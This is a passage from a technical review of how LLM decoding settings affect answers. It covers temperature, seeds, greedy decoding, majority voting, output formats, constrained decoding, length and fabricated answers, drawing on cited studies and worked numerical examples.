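Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, used a weaker measure to test whether sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are more sensitive to temperature than dense ones. Each model answered 240 arithmetic problems four times at each of three temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Mixtral-8x7B, a sparse model, stayed about as consistent as the dense Qwen2.5-3B, while OLMoE-7B, another sparse model, became less consistent as the temperature rose. Unlike the other two, OLMoE-7B had no instruction tuning, the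 training that teaches a model to follow requests, and Grover concludes that instruction tuning matters more than sparsity. This is plausible but not firmly established, because the study compared only three models, which also differ in size and maker.

Grover measured consistency by how much total accuracy varied between runs. A model that got 30% of the problems right every time, but a different 30% each time, would look perfectly consistent by this measure. Grover ran greedy decoding only once, so its "perfect consistency" in the results is an assumption that often fails in the experiments described above.

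### What to do, in order

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) is the first step toward getting the same answer, because random sampling causes most of the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run of either model produced a new text. The variation that remains under greedy decoding occurs only in the few places where two options are almost equally likely (*M-GATE*, 2026).

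A fixed seed helps make answers repeatable when the temperature has to stay above 0. With the same logits, the same seed always gives the same draw. SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, uses the seed to calculate a random amount for each logit, adds it to that logit and picks the token with the highest total. A seed has no effect on greedy decoding, which makes no random draw, and it doesn't stop the logits from changing. It can also make a wrong answer repeatable. At *T* = 1 in the four-city example, about 36% of seeds would select a wrong city, and with stable logits each of those seeds would repeat its wrong city every time.

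The next step is to pin the model version, which prevents changes over weeks and months. A provider can replace the model behind a general name without telling its customers. Akimitsu cites a comparison of two 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, in which accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% while the name stayed the same. Developers should use a dated name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", where the provider offers one. Anyone using a service like OpenRouter should also fix which company runs the model.

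People who run a model themselves also need to keep the hardware the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that greedy outputs can differ between types of GPU even when the model, prompt and software are identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought. In that paper's tests, switching from the usual 16-bit format to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation in accuracy, but 32-bit arithmetic needs more memory or time.

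Batch-invariant serving removes the effect of other users' requests. It is mainly an option for people who run open-weight models, because hosted services do not guarantee determinism, according to *GYROval*. It also works at temperatures above 0 with a seed. The local test by Atil and colleagues suggests that processing one request at a time on the same machine may be enough for a system with little traffic.

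Storing answers is the only method that works with every model, including the commercial ones that ignore or reject temperature. The system saves its first answer to a question and returns the same text, without running the model, whenever that exact question is repeated. A slightly reworded question gets a new answer unless the system can recognise that the question is the same. In the study of drift, changes to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's share of distinct outputs at temperature 0 from 24% to 57%. The developer also has to delete stored answers when the source documents change. Important answers should be checked before they are stored, because every later user who asks the same question will receive any mistake they contain.

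None of these steps makes an answer correct, and consistency can rise while accuracy falls, as it did in part of Akimitsu's exam. Two of the four versions of each problem contained an irrelevant passage. In the five models with no reasoning mode, the passage lowered accuracy from 44% to 30% but raised the consistency score slightly, by about 0.02. These models tended to repeat one wrong answer. In models that reason by default, accuracy fell from 67% to 55% and consistency also fell slightly. The difference is small and based on few models, but it matters to anyone who treats agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy. Five identical answers may all be wrong, so the developer still has to compare them with a verified answer.

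## Settings for answers with one correct option or value

Multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions and questions that ask for a name, date or number usually have one right answer, so software can score them against a key. Greedy decoding is usually at least as accurate as sampling on them. The accuracy lost by sampling depends mainly on how much probability the model assigns to its top answer.

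### What theory predicts

When every answer in a test is a single token, such as the letter of an option, the accuracy of greedy decoding is the share of questions for which the correct answer is the most probable token. The expected accuracy of sampling at *T* = 1 is the mean probability of the correct answer across all questions.

Take 100 questions with two options each. On 80 of them the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6, and on the other 20 a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding scores 80%. Sampling at *T* = 1 scores only

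$$\frac{80\times 0.6+20\times 0.3}{100}=54\%$$

Now suppose a more confident model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.98 on the same 80 questions and 0.02 on the other 20. Greedy decoding still scores 80%, but sampling now scores about 79%.

| Model | Greedy | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (0.6 and 0.3) | 80% | 58.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Confident (0.98 and 0.02) | 80% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 72.5% |

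Temperature barely affects the confident model because it gives the other option almost no probability. The unsure model loses more than 20 points even at *T* = 0.5, so a low temperature can be much worse than greedy decoding.

Sampling can also score higher than greedy decoding. If a model answers 100 two-option questions and gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on 40 of them and 0.45 on the other 60, greedy decoding scores 40% and sampling scores 51% on average. This model is overconfident because it gives its top-ranked options an average probability of 57%, but they are right only 40% of the time.

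Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, worked out how well a model's probabilities must match its accuracy for greedy decoding to be the better choice. They define a calibration error, *E*, as the average gap between the probability a model gives an answer and the real probability that the answer is correct. Greedy decoding is certain to be at least as accurate as sampling if

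$$\bar q_{\text{greedy}}-\bar q_{\text{sampled}}\;\ge\;E_{\text{greedy}}+E_{\text{sampled}}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability the model gives to the answers each method produces. The proof is short. Greedy accuracy cannot be lower than $\bar q_{\text{greedy}}-E_{\text{greedy}}$, and sampling accuracy cannot be higher than $\bar q_{\text{sampled}}+E_{\text{sampled}}$. If greedy answers have an average probability of 0.88 and sampled answers 0.80, greedy decoding must win as long as the two errors add up to less than 0.08. It may still win if they add up to more, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

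A developer can estimate these quantities from a small set of questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues did so with 200 questions about charts and correctly predicted that greedy decoding would beat top-k sampling on a separate set.

### The 2024 study that found no effect

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 2 models, 100 multiple-choice questions from existing tests of science, law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. Each model answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. No model's accuracy changed significantly with temperature.

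Renze and Guven ran further tests on GPT-3.5 alone. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not significantly affect its accuracy with any of five prompting methods, which ranged from asking for the letter alone to asking for step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism. The result was the same on a larger exam of 1,000 questions. GPT-3.5 was also the only model they tested at temperatures above 1, where its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6. They recommended a temperature of 0 because it makes answers more repeatable without reducing accuracy.

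Two of the ten subjects in the larger exam, analytical reasoning from a law-school admission test and SAT mathematics, did show significant differences. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures it got the same question right on some runs and wrong on others. The average hardly changed, because at higher temperatures the model missed some questions it had answered correctly at temperature 0 and correctly answered some it had missed.

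In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects the success rate on individual questions. They tested four open-weight models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% near temperature 0 and fell, or started at zero, rose to a peak and then fell. Average accuracy can therefore stay flat across temperatures even when success rates on individual questions change greatly.

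A non-significant result also doesn't prove that temperature has no effect. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats each temperature as if it had its own set of questions. If a model scores about 70% on 100 questions, two such sets can easily differ by 13 points by chance, so the test would usually miss a real loss of five points. With 1,000 questions the margin is about four points, still too wide to rule out a loss of two or three.

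Each model answered the same questions at every temperature, so a paired test, which compares each question with itself, would have been much more sensitive. The published p-values suggest how insensitive the chosen test was. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if temperature has no effect. With a suitable test and no effect, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but seven of the nine models had values above 0.95, probably because using the same questions made the groups far more alike than the test assumes. Most models' accuracy did decline slightly as the temperature rose.

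Practical guides can easily read too much into results like these. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found no significant effect of temperature across clinical tasks, and suggests that adjusting temperature may become obsolete in healthcare. That conclusion would follow only if the study had also ruled out differences large enough to matter to patients.

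### Whether the result held up

More recent studies confirm that many models barely react to temperatures between 0 and 1, but they have also found clear exceptions.

The most sensitive comparison is in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They asked 1,094 short factual questions on which published sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, and counted an answer as complete only if it gave every verified version. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the share of complete answers from four recent open-weight models changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. They used a paired test, and if the two temperatures led to different verdicts on one question in ten, its margin of error would be about two points, so a five-point loss would have been obvious. The result applies less directly to questions with a single answer, because a complete answer here had to give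 at least two versions.

Temperature also made little difference when a model had to give a number. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 answers to physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Without a solution in the prompt, its average fractional error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197. Adding a correct solution lowered the error to about 0.11, and adding a false one raised it to about 0.36, both far larger changes than temperature made.

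Grover's comparison of sparse and dense models suggests the same, but it is too small to be strong evidence. The two instruction-tuned models kept almost the same accuracy from greedy decoding to *T* = 1, at about 30% for Mixtral-8x7B and 12% for Qwen2.5-3B. OLMoE-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%, or from about 14 correct answers to 9 on 240 arithmetic problems. The study had no dense base model for comparison, so the sparse design may also have contributed to the drop.

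Grover suggests that instruction tuning helps by concentrating probability on the requested kind of answer. A base model spreads its probability over explanations, digressions and other continuations, so sampling is more likely to go wrong. This fits the two-option example, in which temperature had little effect because the model was confident.

Larger models also tolerate higher temperatures. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open-weight models at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, and three of them up to 4.0. In one task, models chose from three options what would have happened if an event had gone differently. The gap between a model's scores at its best and worst temperatures was up to 146% of its average score among models with up to 4 billion parameters, but at most 19% among those with 40 billion or more. Medium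 and large models did slightly better at 1.3.

On that task, the overall correlation between temperature and accuracy was only −0.07, but it was statistically significant. Even a tiny effect can be significant if the sample is large enough. Li and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 in their main tests, which probably made the models look more robust than they would be with temperature alone.

Choosing a temperature for each question according to the ability it seemed to need raised the smallest model's score on one yes/no task from 20% to 50%. The task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would also score about 50%, so the better temperature probably helped the model give a readable answer more than it helped it find the right one. The same method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over three tasks by only about one point, and did not help the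 larger Mixtral-8x7B.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule. It tested 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, mostly because they produced unfinished or unreadable text, while the other seven lost at most 10.

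Some models lost accuracy even below a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% on MMLU-Pro with greedy decoding, 48% at 0.7 and 40% at 1. Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base model, fell from 52% to 43% at 0.7 and stayed there at 1. Its loss between 0.7 and 1.3 was half of Llama's, so the later stages of training affect how much accuracy a model loses as temperature rises.

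La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, so the margins of error are often about 10 points either way. Llama's collapse at *T* = 1.3 is far too large to be chance, and it recurred with different questions and software. Smaller differences are less certain, such as Gemma-3-12B's gain of almost six points between greedy decoding and *T* = 1.

Top-p added little accuracy in the same tests. In six models whose accuracy held up, neither top-p nor three similar methods gained more than 3.3 points over plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1. La Rosa also calculated that the largest true gain was unlikely to exceed nine points. At *T* = 1, a top-p of 0.95 raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 40% to 46%, but greedy decoding still scored eight points higher.

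### Questions about images

Chen and colleagues found larger and more consistent losses from sampling when models answered questions about images. They told the models to answer without written reasoning, and compared greedy decoding with temperature alone, top-p, top-k and other sampling methods on three sets of 900 to 1,920 questions. For each sampling method, they tried several settings and reported the one that scored best on those same questions, which gave sampling an unfair advantage. Greedy decoding still scored higher in nearly every comparison, usually by more than the variation between repeated runs.

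Only top-p sampling at *T* = 1 beat greedy decoding, and only with the older model LLaVA-1.5 on university-level questions. It scored 35.7%, compared with 34.8% for greedy decoding, a difference of about eight questions out of 900 that could easily be chance. LLaVA-1.5 also had the worst-calibrated top answers of the three models, so the theorem gave less reason to expect greedy decoding to win.

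Chen and colleagues examined 177 questions about charts that greedy decoding got right and top-k sampling got wrong. Only 2.5% of the sampled answers meant the same thing as the correct answer. Far more often, the number was badly wrong, as when 2.6 became 26,000, or the answer was of the wrong type, as when 79 became "Yes". A less likely word may be as good as the most likely one in an essay, but in these chart answers it was usually an error.

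The table shows how accuracy changed between greedy decoding and *T* = 1 in some of these tests. For Pan and colleagues, it shows the share of complete answers instead.

| Study | Model | Task | Greedy | *T* = 1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Disputed facts | 22.5% | 22.7% | +0.2 |
| Pan and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Disputed facts | 11.3% | 11.8% | +0.5 |
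| Grover | Mixtral-8x7B | Arithmetic | 30.4% | 30.3% | −0.1 |
| Grover | OLMoE-7B (base) | Arithmetic | 5.8% | 3.8% | −2.0 |
| La Rosa | Gemma-3-12B | MMLU-Pro | 61.0% | 66.7% | +5.7 |
| La Rosa | Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 61.6% | 62.5% | +0.9 |
| La Rosa | Hermes-3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52.0% | 42.7% | −9.3 |
| La Rosa | Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 54.0% | 39.7% | −14.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | General knowledge, text only | 73.2% | 71.2% | −2.0 |
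| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Charts | 83.1% | 76.1% | −7.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | University-level images | 52.6% | 45.7% | −6.9 |

The losses are larger and more frequent than the gains, and the only large gain comes from a test with 50 questions. Greedy decoding is therefore a sensible default for short answers where the model supports it, unless the model's maker warns against low temperatures, as Google does for Gemini 3.

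Reasoning models also need separate testing. On the same three sets of image questions, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored within one point of its greedy-decoding result when it sampled with temperature alone. Chen and colleagues also let the model sample its reasoning and then chose the final answer greedily. This beat temperature sampling by 0.2 to 2.2 points, but on the chart questions it did not beat fully greedy decoding.

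### Sampling several answers and taking the majority

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but when a model writes out its reasoning first, this may not produce the most likely final answer. Suppose a model can start a calculation in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The first always leads to the same wrong answer, and the other two always lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always starts the first way and gets the wrong answer, even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.6.

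Majority voting (also called self-consistency) can recover that answer. The developer runs the question several times at a temperature above 0, extracts the final answer from each run and keeps the most common one. In this example, a single sampled run is right 60% of the time, while a vote of five runs is right 68% of the time and a vote of 21 runs is right 83% of the time.

Voting across sampled answers helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%, voting over five samples lowers the chance of a correct result from 30% to 16%, and voting over 21 lowers it to 3%.

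The results from Orly and colleagues show that many questions could benefit from sampling. On questions of their second type, greedy decoding fails but sampling sometimes succeeds, and for many of the easier ones the best temperature is only just above 0. However, they counted a question as solved if at least one of several answers was right, which is a more generous measure than a vote. If each run has a 0.3 chance of being right, five runs include a right answer 83% of the time, but a vote would choose it only 16% of the time. A system can use a single right answer only if it can recognise it, for example by running a program against tests.

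The main drawback is that 21 runs produce about 21 times as many output tokens as one. Running them in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost. A vote of five can stop as soon as three answers agree, which saves nearly two runs per question when the model gives the same answer almost every time. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, so it suits option letters, numbers and names better than explanations.

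For a one-token answer without reasoning, voting is a slow way to approximate greedy decoding. On the 100 two-option questions at the start of this section, the unsure model scores 54% with one sampled run, 58% with five votes and 67% with 21, while a single greedy run scores 80%. Voting can raise the confident model's score by only about one point.

Some commercial models reject or ignore temperature, so greedy decoding isn't available. For these models, voting across repeated runs may be the best available way to find the model's most likely answer. Voting is worth paying for when the runs often disagree and a test against known answers shows that the majority is right more often than a single run.

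## Keeping answers in the required format and length

Software has to be able to read an answer before it can score it, store it or count it in a vote. A system may need a bare number, a list in brackets or an object in JSON, which labels each value. Format validity is the share of answers that software can read in the requested format. High temperatures lower this share, but a low temperature doesn't guarantee that every answer will be readable.

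### How one token makes an answer unreadable

A standard JSON parser, the program that turns the text into data, rejects the whole object `{"capital": "Canberra", "country": "Australia"` because the closing brace is missing, even though a person would understand it at once. A friendly remark before the object also makes the parser reject it.

Longer answers are more likely to break the required format, just as they are more likely to differ between runs. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the format, a 10-token answer stays readable 99% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only 37%. In practice, the risk varies by token. An odd token in place of a quotation mark can ruin the format, while an odd word inside a quoted sentence does it no harm. Repetition penalties increase the risk because they discourage reusing tokens, and JSON has to reuse the same punctuation marks.

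Raising the temperature increases the risk of a format error slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose the answer needs a closing brace, and the brace's logit is 25 above those of 50,000 other tokens, all of which would break the format. The chance of picking one of those tokens is less than one in a million at *T* = 1, 0.3% at *T* = 1.5 and 16% at *T* = 2. A top-p of 0.9 would exclude them all at *T* = 1.5 but would leave about 18,000 at *T* = 2.

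### The clinical-trial study

*The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications* (Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. In one task, the models read the abstracts of 996 randomised trials and returned the number of people randomised in each. In the other, they read 900 abstracts and returned a list for each, such as [True, False], stating whether it reported a randomised trial and whether it concerned cancer. The table shows the share of answers that software could read.

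| Temperature | Number, GPT-4o | Number, GPT-4o mini | List, GPT-4o | List, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 92.4% |

The missing 1% or so in the number task at low temperatures may be "null" answers rather than format errors. The models were prompted to return "null" if the abstract contained no usable information, and the scoring counted "null" as a failed prediction.

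Accuracy among the readable answers hardly changed with temperature. In the task of identifying randomised trials, 95.7% of GPT-4o's readable answers were correct at both *T* = 0 and *T* = 2, while GPT-4o mini's share fell from 91.5% to 91.1%. In the number task, the share of GPT-4o's readable answers within 1% of the true figure rose from 94.1% to 95.3%.

That rise probably comes from a selection effect. Windisch and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that abstracts that don't state the number outright are more likely to trigger garbled output, which removes the hardest cases from the score. A model that always gets 90 easy abstracts right and gets 10 hard ones right half the time scores 95%. If its answers to eight of the hard ones become unreadable, it scores about 99% on the rest, although it gives fewer correct answers in total. Comparing the temperatures on only the abstracts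 whose answers stayed readable throughout would test this explanation.

Users need answers that are both correct and readable, so unreadable answers should count as wrong. When they do, the share of GPT-4o's numbers within 1% of the truth falls from 92.9% at *T* = 0 to 85.0% at *T* = 2.

Some of the garbled outputs began with the right answer. In one, which started "849 Duits.BOTTOM XTrella", the model gave a number and then kept generating text. A more tolerant parser could have recovered the number.

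The study also limited every answer to ten tokens, so its results are weak evidence about long answers. If the list and the token that ends it take about six tokens, GPT-4o's 93.3% at *T* = 2 corresponds to a little over a 1% risk of breaking the format at each token. At that rate, only about 10% of 200-token objects would keep the required format.

### Very high and very low temperatures

Models start producing nonsense at different temperatures. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, used six models to imitate answers to a consumer survey. From about *T* = 1.6, some responses drifted into strange symbols and fragments of other languages. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports nonsensical responses above 1.8, while several of La Rosa's small models already produced unreadable text at 1.3.

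*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested temperatures up to 10 by asking models to draw a random number and put it in a box that software could find. At temperatures of 2.5 and above, the models often failed to use the box. The paper gives no error rate. The finding matters little for most systems, since OpenAI's API accepts no temperature above 2.

Gupta, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from Indian accountancy exams at *T* = 0.75. They write that lower temperatures made the models more likely to choose none of the options. This is weak evidence, because they give no numbers for the claim and all their published results are from 0.75. Their software looked for a letter after "Answer:" or "Result:", so it could also have missed choices that a model expressed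 differently.

A low temperature could still have this effect on a particular model. If the most probable reply is an explanation that never names an option, greedy decoding will produce it every time, whereas sampling will sometimes produce a letter. But Windisch and colleagues saw no loss of readable answers at low temperatures, and Grover saw almost none. When models were told to output only a number, the choice of model affected compliance far more than the temperature did. Qwen2.5-3B complied every time from greedy decoding to *T* = 1, although most of its numbers were wrong. Mixtral-8x7B complied 59% of the time with greedy decoding and 57% at *T* = 1. OLMoE-7B, the base model, almost never complied.

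Greedy decoding can't repair a format that the model has not learned well. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that with greedy decoding, a parser could not read 23% of the JSON from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 36% of the JSON from MiniCPM-3 4B. Better prompts can help such models. In *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), telling a Llama 3 model to output only valid JSON and marking off the JSON in its examples as code cut unreadable outputs from 16% to 2%.

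### Output schemas and constrained decoding

An output schema lists an answer's fields, the type of value in each and sometimes the permitted values. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and removes all the others before sampling. If $A$ is the set of tokens that remain, then

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j\in A}\exp(z_j/T)}\ \text{ if } i\in A,\qquad p_i=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

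Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 as its first token and an opening brace a probability of 0.2. If the decoder enforces a schema that allows only the brace, the brace has a probability of 1 at any temperature. Where the schema allows any text or any number, temperature works as usual, so at *T* = 2 a correctly quoted string can contain nonsense.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of a valid but wrong answer. A user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produces a calendar entry with the right date, time, guest and topic but a length of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept this entry. On 200 such requests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced valid JSON every time, with or without constrained decoding. But constrained decoding lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%, almost entirely because of wrong durations.

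In Ray's main test, on three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, constrained decoding raised format validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The practical loss was smaller because many of the correct answers produced without the constraint were in a form that software couldn't use. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

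Larger models seem to lose less accuracy when a schema is enforced. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested requests to run a software function. A schema raised the validity of Qwen3-8B's output by 15.5 percentage points and its accuracy by 5.5. Two other models already had perfect validity, and their accuracy didn't change. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the JSON checks more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema on three of these models changed the accuracy of their values by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

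A model that needs to reason should do so before it has to follow a strict format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 51% of hard mathematics problems with the API's JSON mode, 34% with elaborate JSON instructions in the prompt, and 10% when it had to fit its reasoning into structured fields. Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem freely and then putting the finished answer into the schema.

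Commercial schema modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also support only part of the JSON Schema standard, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). On the benchmark's complex documents, switching from a schema in the prompt to these modes lowered validity from 51% to 37%. Developers with large or deeply nested schemas should therefore test both methods.

Few studies have measured how schemas interact with temperature. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) notes that two earlier temperature studies did not consider constrained decoding. Windisch and colleagues did not test it either, but they suggest that a schema might turn garbled answers into well-formed but wrong ones. Without a schema, the system can at least use format errors to detect that something has gone wrong.

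### How the settings affect length

A model stops when it picks a special end-of-answer token or, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, when the text reaches a maximum length. The decoding settings affect length by changing the chance of picking the end-of-answer token.

Raising the temperature can make a model continue past the end of a complete answer or stop before the answer is finished. Suppose an answer is complete and only two tokens are possible: the end token and, two logit points below it, a word that starts another sentence. The model stops there 98% of the time at *T* = 0.5, 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. In the middle of the answer, the end token might be six points behind the other token, and the chance of stopping too early rises from 0.2% at *T* = 1 to 5% at *T* = 2. With a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of other tokens compete with the end token, so at very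 high temperatures the text tends to run on.

Top-p can also either prevent or force a stop. A top-p of 0.9 removes the end token in the middle of the answer, so the model can't stop early. Once the answer is complete, the same top-p at *T* = 0.5 leaves only the end token, so the model always stops.

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, provide the most detailed measurements. They ran three models on four sets of questions and recorded the mean length of the output. These are some of the results with a top-p of 0.9:

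| Model | Questions | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Combining facts | 61 | 65 | 69 | 1,525 |
| Llama-3-70B | Graduate-level science | 437 | 430 | 481 | 3,057 |
| Mistral-7B | School mathematics | 222 | 220 | 329 | 980 |
| Llama-2-7B | Common sense | 213 | 218 | 310 | 2,642 |

Between *T* = 0.5 and *T* = 1, mean answer length changed by no more than 7% for any model on any set. At *T* = 2, answers became much longer but accuracy fell sharply, so the extra text was mostly worthless. On the science questions, top-p kept an average of 1.3 candidate tokens for Llama-3-70B at *T* = 1, but about 74,000 at *T* = 2. Tan and colleagues argue that the extra candidates compete with the tokens that would end the answer.

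There is little evidence on how top-p affects length, because Tan and colleagues kept *p* at 0.9 when they measured it. Their data allow an indirect comparison with a method that changes very little, since it discards only tokens with a probability below 0.0002. At *T* = 1, that method's outputs were between 1% shorter and 7% longer than those with top-p, so a top-p of 0.9 probably has little effect on length at ordinary temperatures.

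Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) also found that temperature had little effect on answer length. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, they asked models questions about COVID-19 treatments at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Without source documents, the mean length stayed between 150.9 and 152.1 tokens. With source documents, it rose from 259.5 to 268.9 tokens, an increase of less than 4%.

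France and Albinsson compared how temperature, prompt wording and model choice affect response length. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.8 added about two words to a response. Asking the model to be creative and consider different aspects of a city added 18 words, and using GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash added 27. They replaced clearly garbled responses with new ones, so their estimate leaves out the worst failures at high temperatures.

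### Instructions and token limits

An instruction is therefore a better way to control length than temperature or top-p. A request for "one sentence" or "at most three bullet points" makes the model more likely to produce the end token at the right place. None of these studies directly compared such a request with a change in temperature, but the prompt in France and Albinsson's experiment had about eight times the effect of changing the temperature across almost the whole range they tried.

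A token limit stops the text at a fixed point but does not make the model more concise, so it can cut off the conclusion of an explanation or the closing brace of a JSON object. Even constrained decoding can't complete an object after the limit. In *templar* (2026), which used models to build templates for radiology reports, 28% of 409 outputs failed strict parsing, mostly because they were incomplete. In another of the paper's tests, the request set no limit, but four of five models still hit a maximum length after producing 11,541 to 21,623 tokens of unfinished JSON.

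The limit still protects against runaway text, which is why Windisch and colleagues set theirs to ten tokens. The limit should be well above the longest normal answer. Many APIs return the reason the model stopped, typically "stop" for a natural ending and "length" for reaching the limit. A system should treat "length" as a failure, even if the text looks complete, and try again with a higher limit or a request for a shorter answer.

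## Whether a lower temperature reduces fabricated answers

In most tests, temperature has only a small effect on false answers, and the direction of the effect differs between models. Developers often lower the temperature to stop a model from making things up. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a guide, supports this practice with an example in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris." at low settings and "Paris, though some consider Lyon a cultural capital." at high settings. The longer answer isn't false, and the guide offers no test results. By contrast, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists greedy and low-temperature decoding among the causes of hallucination.

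### Two causes of a false answer

Sometimes a model ranks the right answer first but random sampling picks another, as in the four-city example. A lower temperature makes this kind of error rarer.

In other cases the model ranks a false answer first because its training data lacked the fact or contained a wrong or outdated version. Greedy decoding then gives the false answer every time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which tests ways to reduce hallucination in industrial systems, leaves the temperature at its default for this reason. The survey's objection to low temperatures also applies to these cases.

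Some questions have no answer, such as one in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) about the elevation of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist. If a system had to answer it from a document that never mentions the mountain, any height it gave would be a fabrication.

Whether greedy decoding helps depends on which response the model ranks first. Suppose one model gives "not in the document" a probability of 0.4 and three invented heights 0.2 each. A second model gives the abstention 0.3 and three invented heights 0.35, 0.2 and 0.15. If each response is a single token, these are the shares of runs in which the two models fabricate a height:

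| Temperature | First model (abstention ranked first) | Second model (invented height ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 68% | 72% |

Lowering the temperature always reduces fabrication in the first model. In the second, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces fabrication slightly, because the less likely heights lose probability. Below 0.5, the abstention also loses probability to the most likely height, and fabrication rises to 100%.

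A real model will rank abstention first on some questions and an invented answer first on others. With these probabilities, greedy decoding produces fewer fabricated answers than sampling at *T* = 1 if abstention ranks first on more than a third of the questions, and more if it ranks first on less than a third. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce fabrication in one model and increase it in another.

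Greedy decoding can also pick an invented answer when abstaining is more likely than any single invented answer, because the probability of abstaining is split among several wordings. For example, a model might give "The", "There" and "I" probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 as the first token of an abstention, and give the first tokens of two invented heights 0.3 and 0.2. Abstaining has a total probability of 0.5, but greedy decoding always picks the height with 0.3. Telling the model to abstain with one fixed phrase, such as "Not in the document", could prevent this by putting most of that 0.5 on a single first token.

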